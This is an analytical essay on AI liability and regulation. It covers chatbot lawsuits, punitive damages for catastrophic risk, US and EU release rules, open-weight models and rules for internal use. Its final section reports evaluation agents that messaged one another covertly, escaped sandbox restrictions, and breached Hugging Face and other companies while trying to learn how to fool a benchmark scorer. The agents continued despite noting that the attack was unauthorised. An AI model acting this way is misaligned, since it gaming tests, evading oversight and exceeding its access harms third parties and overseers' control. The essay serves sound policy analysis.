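Suits over chatbots are testing whether courts will accept the comparison. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets users talk to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead, which suggested that a chatbot app can be a product. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so the court will not rule on whether the app was defective. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who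 died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) describes both suits as tests of whether developers owe users a duty of care. As of December 2025, no court had decided whether a chatbot's developer was liable, as Bexis (2025) noted on a blog about drug and device law.

Causation is hard to prove in these cases because a suicide rarely has one cause. But courts have dealt with harder evidence, and here the victims are identifiable, the defendants can pay, and the chat logs record what the software wrote.

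In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on ten counts that included negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (National Law Review, *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability*, 2026). By November, according to Dickinson Wright, the state was asking for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. A court that granted the injunction would be imposing an ex ante rule through a liability suit.

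The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects even if they weren't careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) predicts that the directive will make compensation easier to obtain. But the directive would not help the delivery company, because it compensates only individuals and excludes property used solely for professional purposes.

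The European Commission proposed a second measure in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped businesses as well. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but once they had shown that a company broke a relevant duty of care, courts could have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European delivery company would therefore have to rely mainly on its own country's negligence law and face the problems of proof that the directive was meant to ease.

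### When the harm is larger than the company

Take another illustrative case, a developer worth $50 billion whose work creates a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year.

A court can't collect more than the company has, so the company can expect to pay at most

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year,

which is 5% of the expected harm. Suppose a security programme would cost $100 million a year and halve the risk. It would spare the public an average of $500 million a year, but would lower the company's expected payments by only $25 million. If liability were its only reason to act, the company would not buy the programme.

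Strict liability doesn't solve this problem, because it makes a company liable in more cases without giving it more money to pay with. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, has published a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It argues that victims can't prove negligence or a defect when a few laboratories hold all the evidence. That is a good reason to drop the requirement to prove either, and victims would win more often, but they would still have only $50 billion to divide among losses of $1 trillion.

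A richer developer would pay a larger share, and some AI companies are worth far more than $50 billion. But a disaster on this scale might destroy much of the company's value, and few victims could collect if it killed most of them or shut down the courts. A model could do this much damage without being AGI, for example by helping terrorists start a pandemic, though people who expect AGI soon will probably think such disasters more likely.

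### Weil's remedy

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He would charge developers for that risk earlier, in smaller cases where they can still pay. If an accident showed that a developer had also risked something much worse, the court would add punitive damages, a sum beyond the victim's loss. His post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that this would require new law because victims now generally have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only in narrow circumstances.

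The $50 billion developer shows how the calculation might work. Ordinary liability leaves $950 million of its expected yearly harm unpaid. Suppose the same weaknesses also create a 10% chance each year of a smaller accident, in which its agents do $200 million of damage to other companies' systems. For the developer to face the whole cost of the risk, the punitive damages *D* in the smaller case must satisfy

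0.10 × *D* = $950 million,

so *D* is $9.5 billion. The company can afford that. If the $100 million security programme halves both risks, it now saves the company about $500 million a year, and the company has a reason to buy it.

Weil would also adjust the award, because some accidents have little connection to catastrophic risk. In an online comment, he explains that punitive damages would apply only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. He calls the strength of this connection the elasticity. If precautions that reduce the smaller risk by 10% also reduce the catastrophic risk by 10%, the elasticity is 1, and the developer would owe the full $9.5 billion. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 2%, the elasticity is 0.2, and a simple version of the formula would give $1.9 billion.

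The method works only if warning accidents are fairly common, which with these numbers means at least about once every 50 years. If the chance of the smaller accident were 1% a year, *D* would be $95 billion, and the company would again owe more than it has.

Compulsory insurance would make more money available to pay claims. Weil's framework would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk by him. Insurers would also have a reason to inspect developers and refuse to cover reckless ones, so the insurance requirement would in practice work like a licence issued by a private company. But no insurer could cover the $1 trillion loss in the example. Keith reports that panellists discussed the Price-Anderson Act, which requires American nuclear operators to buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious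 accident. That pool comes to roughly $16 billion, less than 2% of the loss in the example, and the act limits the operators' liability above it.

### Objections to the remedy

Weil takes seriously the worry that developers would learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making catastrophe less likely. The public would then lose the warnings those accidents provide. He would therefore give elasticity a lot of weight in the formula. This works only if courts can estimate elasticity, and it doesn't address developers that hide accidents, so the remedy probably needs mandatory incident reporting as well.

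Courts would have to decide who caused the accident. Axios notes that responsibility may be divided among the maker of the model, a cloud provider, the company that customised the agent and the user who gave it the task. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, the model's maker may not even know that the agent exists. Courts would also have to decide whether the accident and the feared catastrophe have the same cause. If an agent used a leaked password, it may have a general tendency to break rules when it is stuck, or the retailer may have set its permissions badly. Only the first explanation would reveal much about the risk of catastrophe, and each side would find experts to support the explanation it preferred.

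Estimating the risk of the catastrophe may be harder still. If a jury believes that the yearly risk is 0.01% rather than 0.1%, the punitive damages fall from $9.5 billion to $950 million, and informed people disagree about such risks by more than a factor of ten. If the feared disaster is an AI system escaping human control, the jury would in effect be ruling on how capable today's models will become. Weil's remedy therefore depends much more on the forecast than ordinary liability does. Weil writes in his post that most objections to it come from people who doubt that AI poses catastrophic risks or that such a law could pass. A legislature could ask an expert agency to publish the risk estimates, but it would then have created much of the regulator that liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

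The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be lawful. In the example, the punitive damages are almost 48 times the compensation.

Liability may also discourage useful work. Reason argues that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. The objection is fairly weak for ordinary accidents, since a product whose revenue can't cover the damage it does may not be worth selling. It is stronger where a model's benefits go mostly to people who don't pay the developer, such as patients who gain from a new drug. The developer would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit, and might hold back a model that would do more good than harm. Weil's punitive damages would magnify any error in a court's risk estimate, which could cost a company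 billions of dollars.

### Harm that nobody can undo

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation as ways to control risk. He argued that liability works better when companies know more than regulators about their own risks, and that regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm they cause or might escape a lawsuit. Frontier AI meets both conditions, because developers know far more than governments about their models but couldn't pay for the harm from a catastrophe.

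Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung conclude that tort law should mostly be a "gap-filler" until proper regulation exists. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on people who have no say.

This reply is right about incentives, but a developer can also misjudge the risk. Damages will not deter a company that sincerely believes its system is safe, because it never expects to pay them. A founder who thinks superintelligence will transform the world may not care much about a court judgment either. Such mistakes are tolerable when the harm is ordinary, because the company pays, learns and behaves differently the next time. An irreversible disaster may leave no chance to do so, which is why some people think only ex ante rules can deal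 with such harm. Weil's remedy weakens their argument only if smaller accidents come first, because developers would then have to pay before the disaster.

Ex ante rules can supplement liability. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Secretary could do this even if the developer couldn't pay damages or believed its model was safe, but an official would have to recognise the danger in time. Liability gives developers a reason to look for dangers that officials would miss, so a government that fears catastrophe has good grounds to want both liability and ex ante rules.

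### The American proposals

Members of Congress have proposed liability laws that would treat the delivery company quite differently.

| Proposal | Effect on developers | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Liable for harm from AI products | Carelessness, poor warnings, a broken promise or a dangerous defect |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Liable, along with operators, when agents hack | Developers lacked reasonable safeguards, or operators' agents caused damage recklessly |
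| CLAIM Act (draft) | Easier for third parties to sue | Harm by an agent |
| RISE Act | Protected from many civil suits | The developer meets disclosure rules |

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, covers almost any software that makes decisions or helps people make them, with no threshold for compute or capability. Its definition of a product's design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer whose AI agent stole passwords couldn't argue that nobody designed it to do that. A court could also infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened, without proof of exactly what went wrong, which would help a victim who can't inspect the model.

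The AI LEAD Act would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability for harm. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. If a developer is insolvent, the victim could instead sue the company that deployed the agent. That might be enough for the delivery company, but a retailer can't pay for a catastrophe that bankrupted an AI laboratory.

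The example shows two gaps in the text. The headings of the bill's liability sections refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but only attorneys general and individuals are listed as able to sue, so it is unclear whether the delivery company could. Defects are also judged as of "the time of sale or distribution", which is hard to apply to an agent that escapes while its developer is still testing it. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would create very similar claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), and would also repeal Section 230 after two years.

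On 1 October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which addresses the problem of intent in hacking law. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to add reasonable safeguards to an agent they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage. The "had reason to know" standard is useful because a developer couldn't protect itself by not testing its agent. But recklessness is a state of mind, and an agent may not have one, so courts would probably have to consider whether the operator behaved recklessly. Keith's panellists warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law.

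Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 7 October 2026). Crowell & Moring describe both this draft and the Hawley and Murphy bill as ways to hold developers and operators liable for hacking. The CLAIM Act is meant to help third parties like the delivery company.

None of these three proposals depends on the path claim. They cover harms that agents already cause, and they would be just as sound if AI never became much more capable. At a hearing in September 2026, Hawley said he didn't know whether AI threatens humanity's existence but still argued for liability, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. None of the three solves the problem of limited assets, however. Murphy's threat of prison for executives comes closest, because it deters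 people whose company can't pay, though it too works only if courts still function after the disaster. The Future of Life Institute's bill depends more on the forecast, since there is little reason to single out the most powerful systems unless one expects them to become catastrophically dangerous, which could happen without AGI.

A safe harbour gives companies legal protection if they meet certain conditions. According to NBC News Clone, a site that adapts NBC's reports, Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would shield developers from many civil suits if they disclose enough about their products. The bill concerns the use of AI by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, who would remain responsible for the advice they give with it. The bill is therefore based on the assumption that a competent person checks the AI's output. That assumption is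 reasonable while AI is a tool, but much less so if systems start to outperform the professionals who are supposed to catch their mistakes. The bill would not help the developer of the maintenance agent, since no doctor or lawyer stood between the agent and the delivery company.

ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, considers a broader bargain in which developers of agents would get immunity in return for audits and disclosure. This could encourage companies to accept outside scrutiny before any law requires it. But the auditors' standards would then have to give companies the reason to prevent harm that lawsuits give them now, and a company that met last year's standard would have little financial reason to look for new dangers. Legislators can update the standard in time if models improve slowly, but if they improve quickly, the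 AI LEAD Act has the safer rule, under which a court may count compliance with safety regulations in a developer's favour but compliance doesn't end the case.

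## Release rules and open-weight models

Release rules apply when a company is about to let other people use a model, whereas a court can award damages only after a model has hurt someone. In June 2026, three designs for US release rules appeared within about eight days: Executive Order 14409 (which President Trump signed on 2 June), a blueprint from OpenAI, and a framework from Anthropic. These designs, the bills in Congress and the EU's law differ mainly in who decides what happens after a bad test result.

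| Type of rule | Example | Who decides on release | Main evidence | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Laws in California, New York and Illinois | The developer | Its own tests | It publishes a summary of the risks and can still release |
| Voluntary testing | Executive Order 14409 | The developer | Classified government tests of hacking ability | The order prescribes nothing |
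| Required testing | OpenAI's blueprint | The developer | A federal evaluation | It publishes the findings and its response, and can still release |
| Independent assessment | FRONTIER Act | The developer, unless the danger is imminent | A licensed private assessor's review | The assessor prescribes corrections and reports imminent danger |
| Power to block | Anthropic's October draft bill | The developer, unless a federal judge intervenes | Reports from registered evaluators | Suspension if the harm would be large and imminent |
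| Power to block | EU AI Act | The developer, unless the European Commission intervenes | The Commission's own evaluation | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Licensing | Certification of new models | The government | Whatever the licence requires | No release |

### Tests without a veto

A disclosure law relies on other people to react to what a developer reports. A developer whose tests show that a model can help with cyberattacks may still release it, but customers and insurers can read about the risk, and a victim's lawyer can quote the report. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while those that passed closely match what companies already do. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds similar reporting duties in an earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act. Such laws change little at a careful company, but they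 stop it from quietly dropping a practice when a rival gets ahead.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes compulsory testing of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate their abilities and safeguards. It could recommend changes but not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to refuse unevaluated models, which would give companies a commercial reason to cooperate.

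The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that this requirement is limited by CAISI's capacity. If five companies each released a model every two months and CAISI could finish one evaluation a month, 18 of the 30 models released each year would go untested. The institute adds that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement. Because there are only about five leading companies to assess, it thinks a government team might be faster and more independent than the private assessors OpenAI wants for periodic reviews.

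OpenAI's blueprint doesn't specify what should happen if CAISI finds a model dangerous and its developer releases it anyway. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, expects that security officials would intervene with or without explicit authority, and that the large laboratories would comply. He quotes Dean Ball, co-author of the proposal to regulate AI companies instead of models, who wants a civilian agency to do mostly unclassified testing. Ball worries that classified testing could become a licensing system that no legislature voted for. By September, OpenAI was asking governments to agree on safety standards for when development should slow or stop, which is hard to reconcile with an evaluator that can't stop a release.

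The executive order sets up classified tests of the kind Ball worries about. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners. A draft had allowed 90 days, but companies argued this would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the reviews could miss dangers if developers decline to take part, the definition is too narrow or the review is too short.

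The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the order as ruling out mandatory licensing, but the order provides only that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licence or permit requirement. Congress remains free to create one, and officials keep whatever powers they have under other laws.

They used one of those powers ten days later. On 12 June Anthropic halted access to two of its models because of US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July, a day after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes this as the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model, and relays reports that officials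 had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) says it is difficult to see a coherent strategy in the administration's actions. The United States can evidently block a model already, but it lacks a procedure for telling companies beforehand what would count as failing.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 doesn't provide one. Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would not be breaking the law.

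### The power to block

Anthropic (2026) wants the government to be able to block or deter dangerous releases. Its framework would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations, provided that their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would cover well-funded laboratories that sell nothing, a group the state laws largely miss. Each covered developer would have to hire an outside evaluator to read its unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models and publish a separate opinion.

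A government agency could act if the required reports or evaluations were missing, or if the evaluator was biased, unqualified, or given too little time or access. It could also act if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could impose fines, forbid further releases until the developer corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

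Anthropic offers these powers as options, along with ways to limit them. One limit would bar the agency from acting on its own estimate of the danger. That would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked, but it would also make the agency rely heavily on the evaluator. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may choose a lenient one, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the good ones to companies.

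The Institute for Security and Technology likens this design to the testing regime of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the comparison is loose. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified the design, whereas a developer under Anthropic's framework could release a model without anyone's approval. Aviation regulators can also draw on decades of accident investigations, but nobody has comparable data on catastrophes caused by AI.

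The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October is narrower, judging by a Politico report relayed in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Department of Commerce, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other part of the government could suspend a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no disclosed incident has yet caused harm on this scale.

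Anthropic had an obvious interest in requiring a judge's approval, because it had just lost the use of two models for almost three weeks. The requirement is still sensible, because a government that can shut off a company's product without a judge's approval can abuse that power. The word "imminent" is more worrying, because an evaluator can hardly find an imminent danger in a model it hasn't been able to examine. In June Anthropic would have let an agency act when a developer had skipped its evaluation, but under the October draft, as reported, a missing evaluation would not be enough to block a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

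The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders without first asking a judge, but its ordinary assessments would use a different test from those orders. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), licensed private organisations would examine developers that, over three years, had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The organisations would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $20 billion and a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the model passes. An assessor who put the chance at 5% would calculate an expected harm of $50 billion and fail the same model.

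Nobody can measure that probability well, so the assessor's forecast of AI may determine the result. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does give assessors a reason to be careful, because an assessor can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate correction.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before release, so these powers are closer to product recall than to licensing.

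Under licensing, by contrast, a model stays unreleased until an official allows it. Semafor reports that Representative Ro Khanna wants the government to certify new models. The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would go further. According to The Standard, it would keep developers from deploying any unreleased system above 10^25 operations until the new regulator was ready. A slow agency would therefore hold back those systems under this bill, whereas under OpenAI's plan it would let untested models reach the public.

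None of the American proposals for federal testing or blocking has passed. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft by Senate negotiators that included a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. After Democrats won both chambers in November, Representative Lori Trahan began reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

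### Use or capability

The value of these gates depends partly on where harm comes from. A model that gives medical advice may be safe when a doctor checks the advice and dangerous when a clinic uses the model to replace the doctor. A test before release can't show which will happen, but a health regulator can set rules for clinics. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They observed that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is marketing or fraud. If most harm depends on how a model is used, the rules should apply to the businesses that deploy AI in each sector, and a release gate mainly delays the benefits.

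Instructions for making a pathogen are different, because licensing clinics won't stop someone who wants to misuse them, and one success could kill a great many people. Apart from defences outside the model, only the developer can stop this, by withholding the ability or watching for attempts to use it.

A rough calculation shows how the forecast affects the choice. Let *p* be the chance that a model would cause a disaster, *H* the cost of the disaster, and *q* the chance that the gate would catch the problem and prevent it. If the gate delays release by *d* months, and the new model is worth *B* more per month than the one it replaces, the gate is worthwhile when

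*p* × *q* × *H* > *d* × *B*.

Suppose a release gate delays a model by one month, the model would bring $1 billion a month in benefits, and the gate stops half of dangerous models. Someone who expects AI to stay roughly as it is might put the chance that a model is dangerous (*p*) at 0.01% and the harm it would cause (*H*) at $10 billion. The gate then prevents an average of $500,000 in harm and costs $1 billion. Someone who thinks AGI is close might put *p* at 1% and *H* at $1 trillion, in which case the gate prevents an average of $5 billion in harm. But if tests catch only one dangerous model in 20, that figure drops to $500 million, and the gate isn't worth the delay.

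So a pessimistic forecast doesn't justify a gate unless the tests are reasonably good and someone acts on them.

### Releases that nobody can undo

Anthropic could suspend its models in June because it controlled access to them. If it had published their weights, people might already have made copies, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware could have kept using the models. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't see what they do with it.

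Most release rules are written on the assumption that the developer keeps control of the model. OpenAI wants CAISI to consider a model together with its safeguards, which makes sense for a service that runs on the company's own computers. Someone testing an open-weight model should measure what it can do without safeguards, because users should be expected to remove them. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this difference by listing the release of a model's parameters as an example of a "substantial modification", so a developer that had offered a model only as a service might have to publish a new report before releasing its parameters. The EU exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk, but its power to recall a model can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

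A requirement that danger be imminent works especially badly for open-weight models. On the day of release, the harm may be months away because nobody has yet worked out how to misuse the model. By the time the danger is imminent, the weights are already public and a judge can no longer stop their release.

#### The marginal-risk test

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open-weight releases by their marginal risk, which is the risk an open model adds to what exists already. An analyst first names a specific threat, such as phishing or a biological attack, then estimates the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then assesses the evidence that open models make the threat worse, estimates how easily defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor,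 Bommasani and colleagues found that the research then available was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons.

The test prevents people from blaming open models for information that anyone can find in a library. Its weakness is that the baseline rises with each release. If each new model raises an amateur's chance of making a weapon by 10% over the previous model, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the chance is about 2.6 times as high. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk avoids this problem by excluding only information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. But a regulator might then restrict a model that adds almost nothing to what people can already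 download.

#### Competition and common failures

Open models give customers an alternative to a few large suppliers. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to an AI company, and a start-up can build a product without worrying that its supplier will raise prices or become its competitor. Outside researchers can also look inside the model for flaws.

The June suspension illustrates the danger of monoculture that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Every business that had built on Anthropic's two models lost them at once, while a business with a copy of an open model would have carried on. A developer can recall a closed model because it controls access, but that control also makes the model a single point of failure. Openness alone doesn't guarantee variety, though. If thousands of companies build on one popular open model, they may all share a flaw that no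 central supplier can repair for them.

These arguments are strong for today's ordinary uses of AI, but a single release could do more harm as systems approach AGI. If a published model could do most cognitive work, criminals and hostile governments could use it as well as hospitals, and nobody could shut down every copy if it were misaligned. A model good at AI research could also help whoever downloaded it build something more capable, although running many copies would require a lot of hardware.

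The competition argument for open weights also grows stronger near AGI, because a company that alone controlled such a system could have enormous power over everyone else. That is a good reason to spread access and oversight more widely, but doing so doesn't require publishing the parameters. A law could make developers serve customers on equal terms or give independent researchers deep access, and officials could reverse either measure if it proved dangerous.

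#### What four months would buy

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If the length of tasks AI can complete also doubles every four months, the best open model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed one. A regulator who blocked the first closed model with a dangerous ability could therefore expect an open model with the same ability about four months later, unless the block covered open models too.

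If a foreign company published a comparable model first, a limit on American open models would barely delay the danger, and people would still lose the benefits of an American open model. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where an American release rule doesn't apply. A longer delay would require governments to cooperate.

The estimate is also an average across benchmarks, so the gap may be longer or shorter for the abilities that matter most. Release rules can also affect the gap. Developers can use distillation to copy some of a closed model's skill, so keeping the closed model private may also slow the open ones. Anthropic's framework would have companies report attempts at unauthorised distillation to the government and to one another.

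Four months is enough time to repair many known software flaws, especially if the developer gives defenders early access to the model that can find them. A 30-day review like the one in the executive order would take up about a quarter of that time. Defences against biological attack take much longer to build. Anthropic says the most important ones, such as disease surveillance and stockpiles, take years. A four-month delay therefore helps little against biological threats unless governments started preparing long before.

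Developers could release models in stages. A company would first offer a model as a service, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if necessary, and publish the parameters some months later if no serious danger appeared. Customers who need their own copy would have to wait, and some small laboratories can't afford to run a service. A law could limit these burdens by requiring the delay only for models that, with their safeguards removed, perform well on tests of specific dangerous abilities. Mistakes with those models would be the hardest to correct. Developers could still publish most open models immediately.

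## Rules for training and use inside the developer

Staged release works if a model does no harm until outsiders can use it. Most of the rules described so far assume this, which is reasonable for a chatbot that causes harm only when someone misuses it, but much less reasonable if the path claim is true. A system that can act on its own could damage other people's computers while its developer is still testing it. One that can do AI research could help build a far more capable successor before anyone outside the company knows it exists. If either is likely, rules have to apply during training, testing and internal use (a developer's use of its own model before or without public release).

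The faster models improve, the further a company's internal models will be ahead of the ones inspectors see under a rule that applies only at release. Suppose a company uses each model internally for six months before selling it, and the length of tasks its models can complete doubles every four months. When a model is released, the newest internal model can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long (2^(6/4)). If AI help with research cut the doubling time to two months, the newest internal model could handle tasks 8 times as long (2^(6/2)).

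### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity problems, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant most of the agents to work separately and without internet access. But according to OpenAI, they had found a way to leave one another messages during training in May and had reached the internet later that month. One OpenAI team noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to the agents' message board, but they decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

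The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. The agents took over servers at Hugging Face and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also got into systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, another cloud company. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents only on 20 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI disclosed this the next day.

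OpenAI investigated with help from outside security advisers and published a 37-page report. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 that joined the attack. OpenAI had asked them to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July, so they could describe the attack much better than the months of training before it. OpenAI's report leaves out the instructions the company gave the agents.

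The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers without solving the problems, but expected the scorer to notice. OpenAI found that its version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had reached its answer, so the attack gained the agents nothing. Nearly all the problems the agents discussed came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, but the attack continued.

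OpenAI locked away the parameters of the model most responsible and delayed its largest training runs. On 18 August it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy. Its September post *Path to Astra* says that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, paused its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during training. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

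These pauses show that a developer can stop a training run at short notice. But OpenAI decided when to stop, what to stop and when to start again, and a less worried competitor could have kept going.

### Late rules or poor security

Rules that apply only at release would not have covered the model that led the attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it. The damage happened during a safety test. Laws that require more testing before release could make such accidents more common unless they also set standards for how developers contain the models they test.

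But the breach also looks like an ordinary security failure. OpenAI missed or misjudged warnings in May and June, ran the agents with reduced safeguards and took a week to notice what the agents had done. Laboratories have to keep viruses contained, and nobody justifies that rule with a forecast about the future of virology. On this view, developers need better isolation, faster monitoring and someone with the authority to stop a test, and computer-misuse law should hold them liable when they fail. The main legal obstacle is the requirement of intent, which the proposals on agent hacking already address.

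The security explanation accounts well for most of what went wrong in July. But OpenAI considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The agents kept looking for ways out, and within days of OpenAI rebuilding the service they had used for messages, they were communicating through it again. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The escape in September, after OpenAI had strengthened its controls, partly supports their view.

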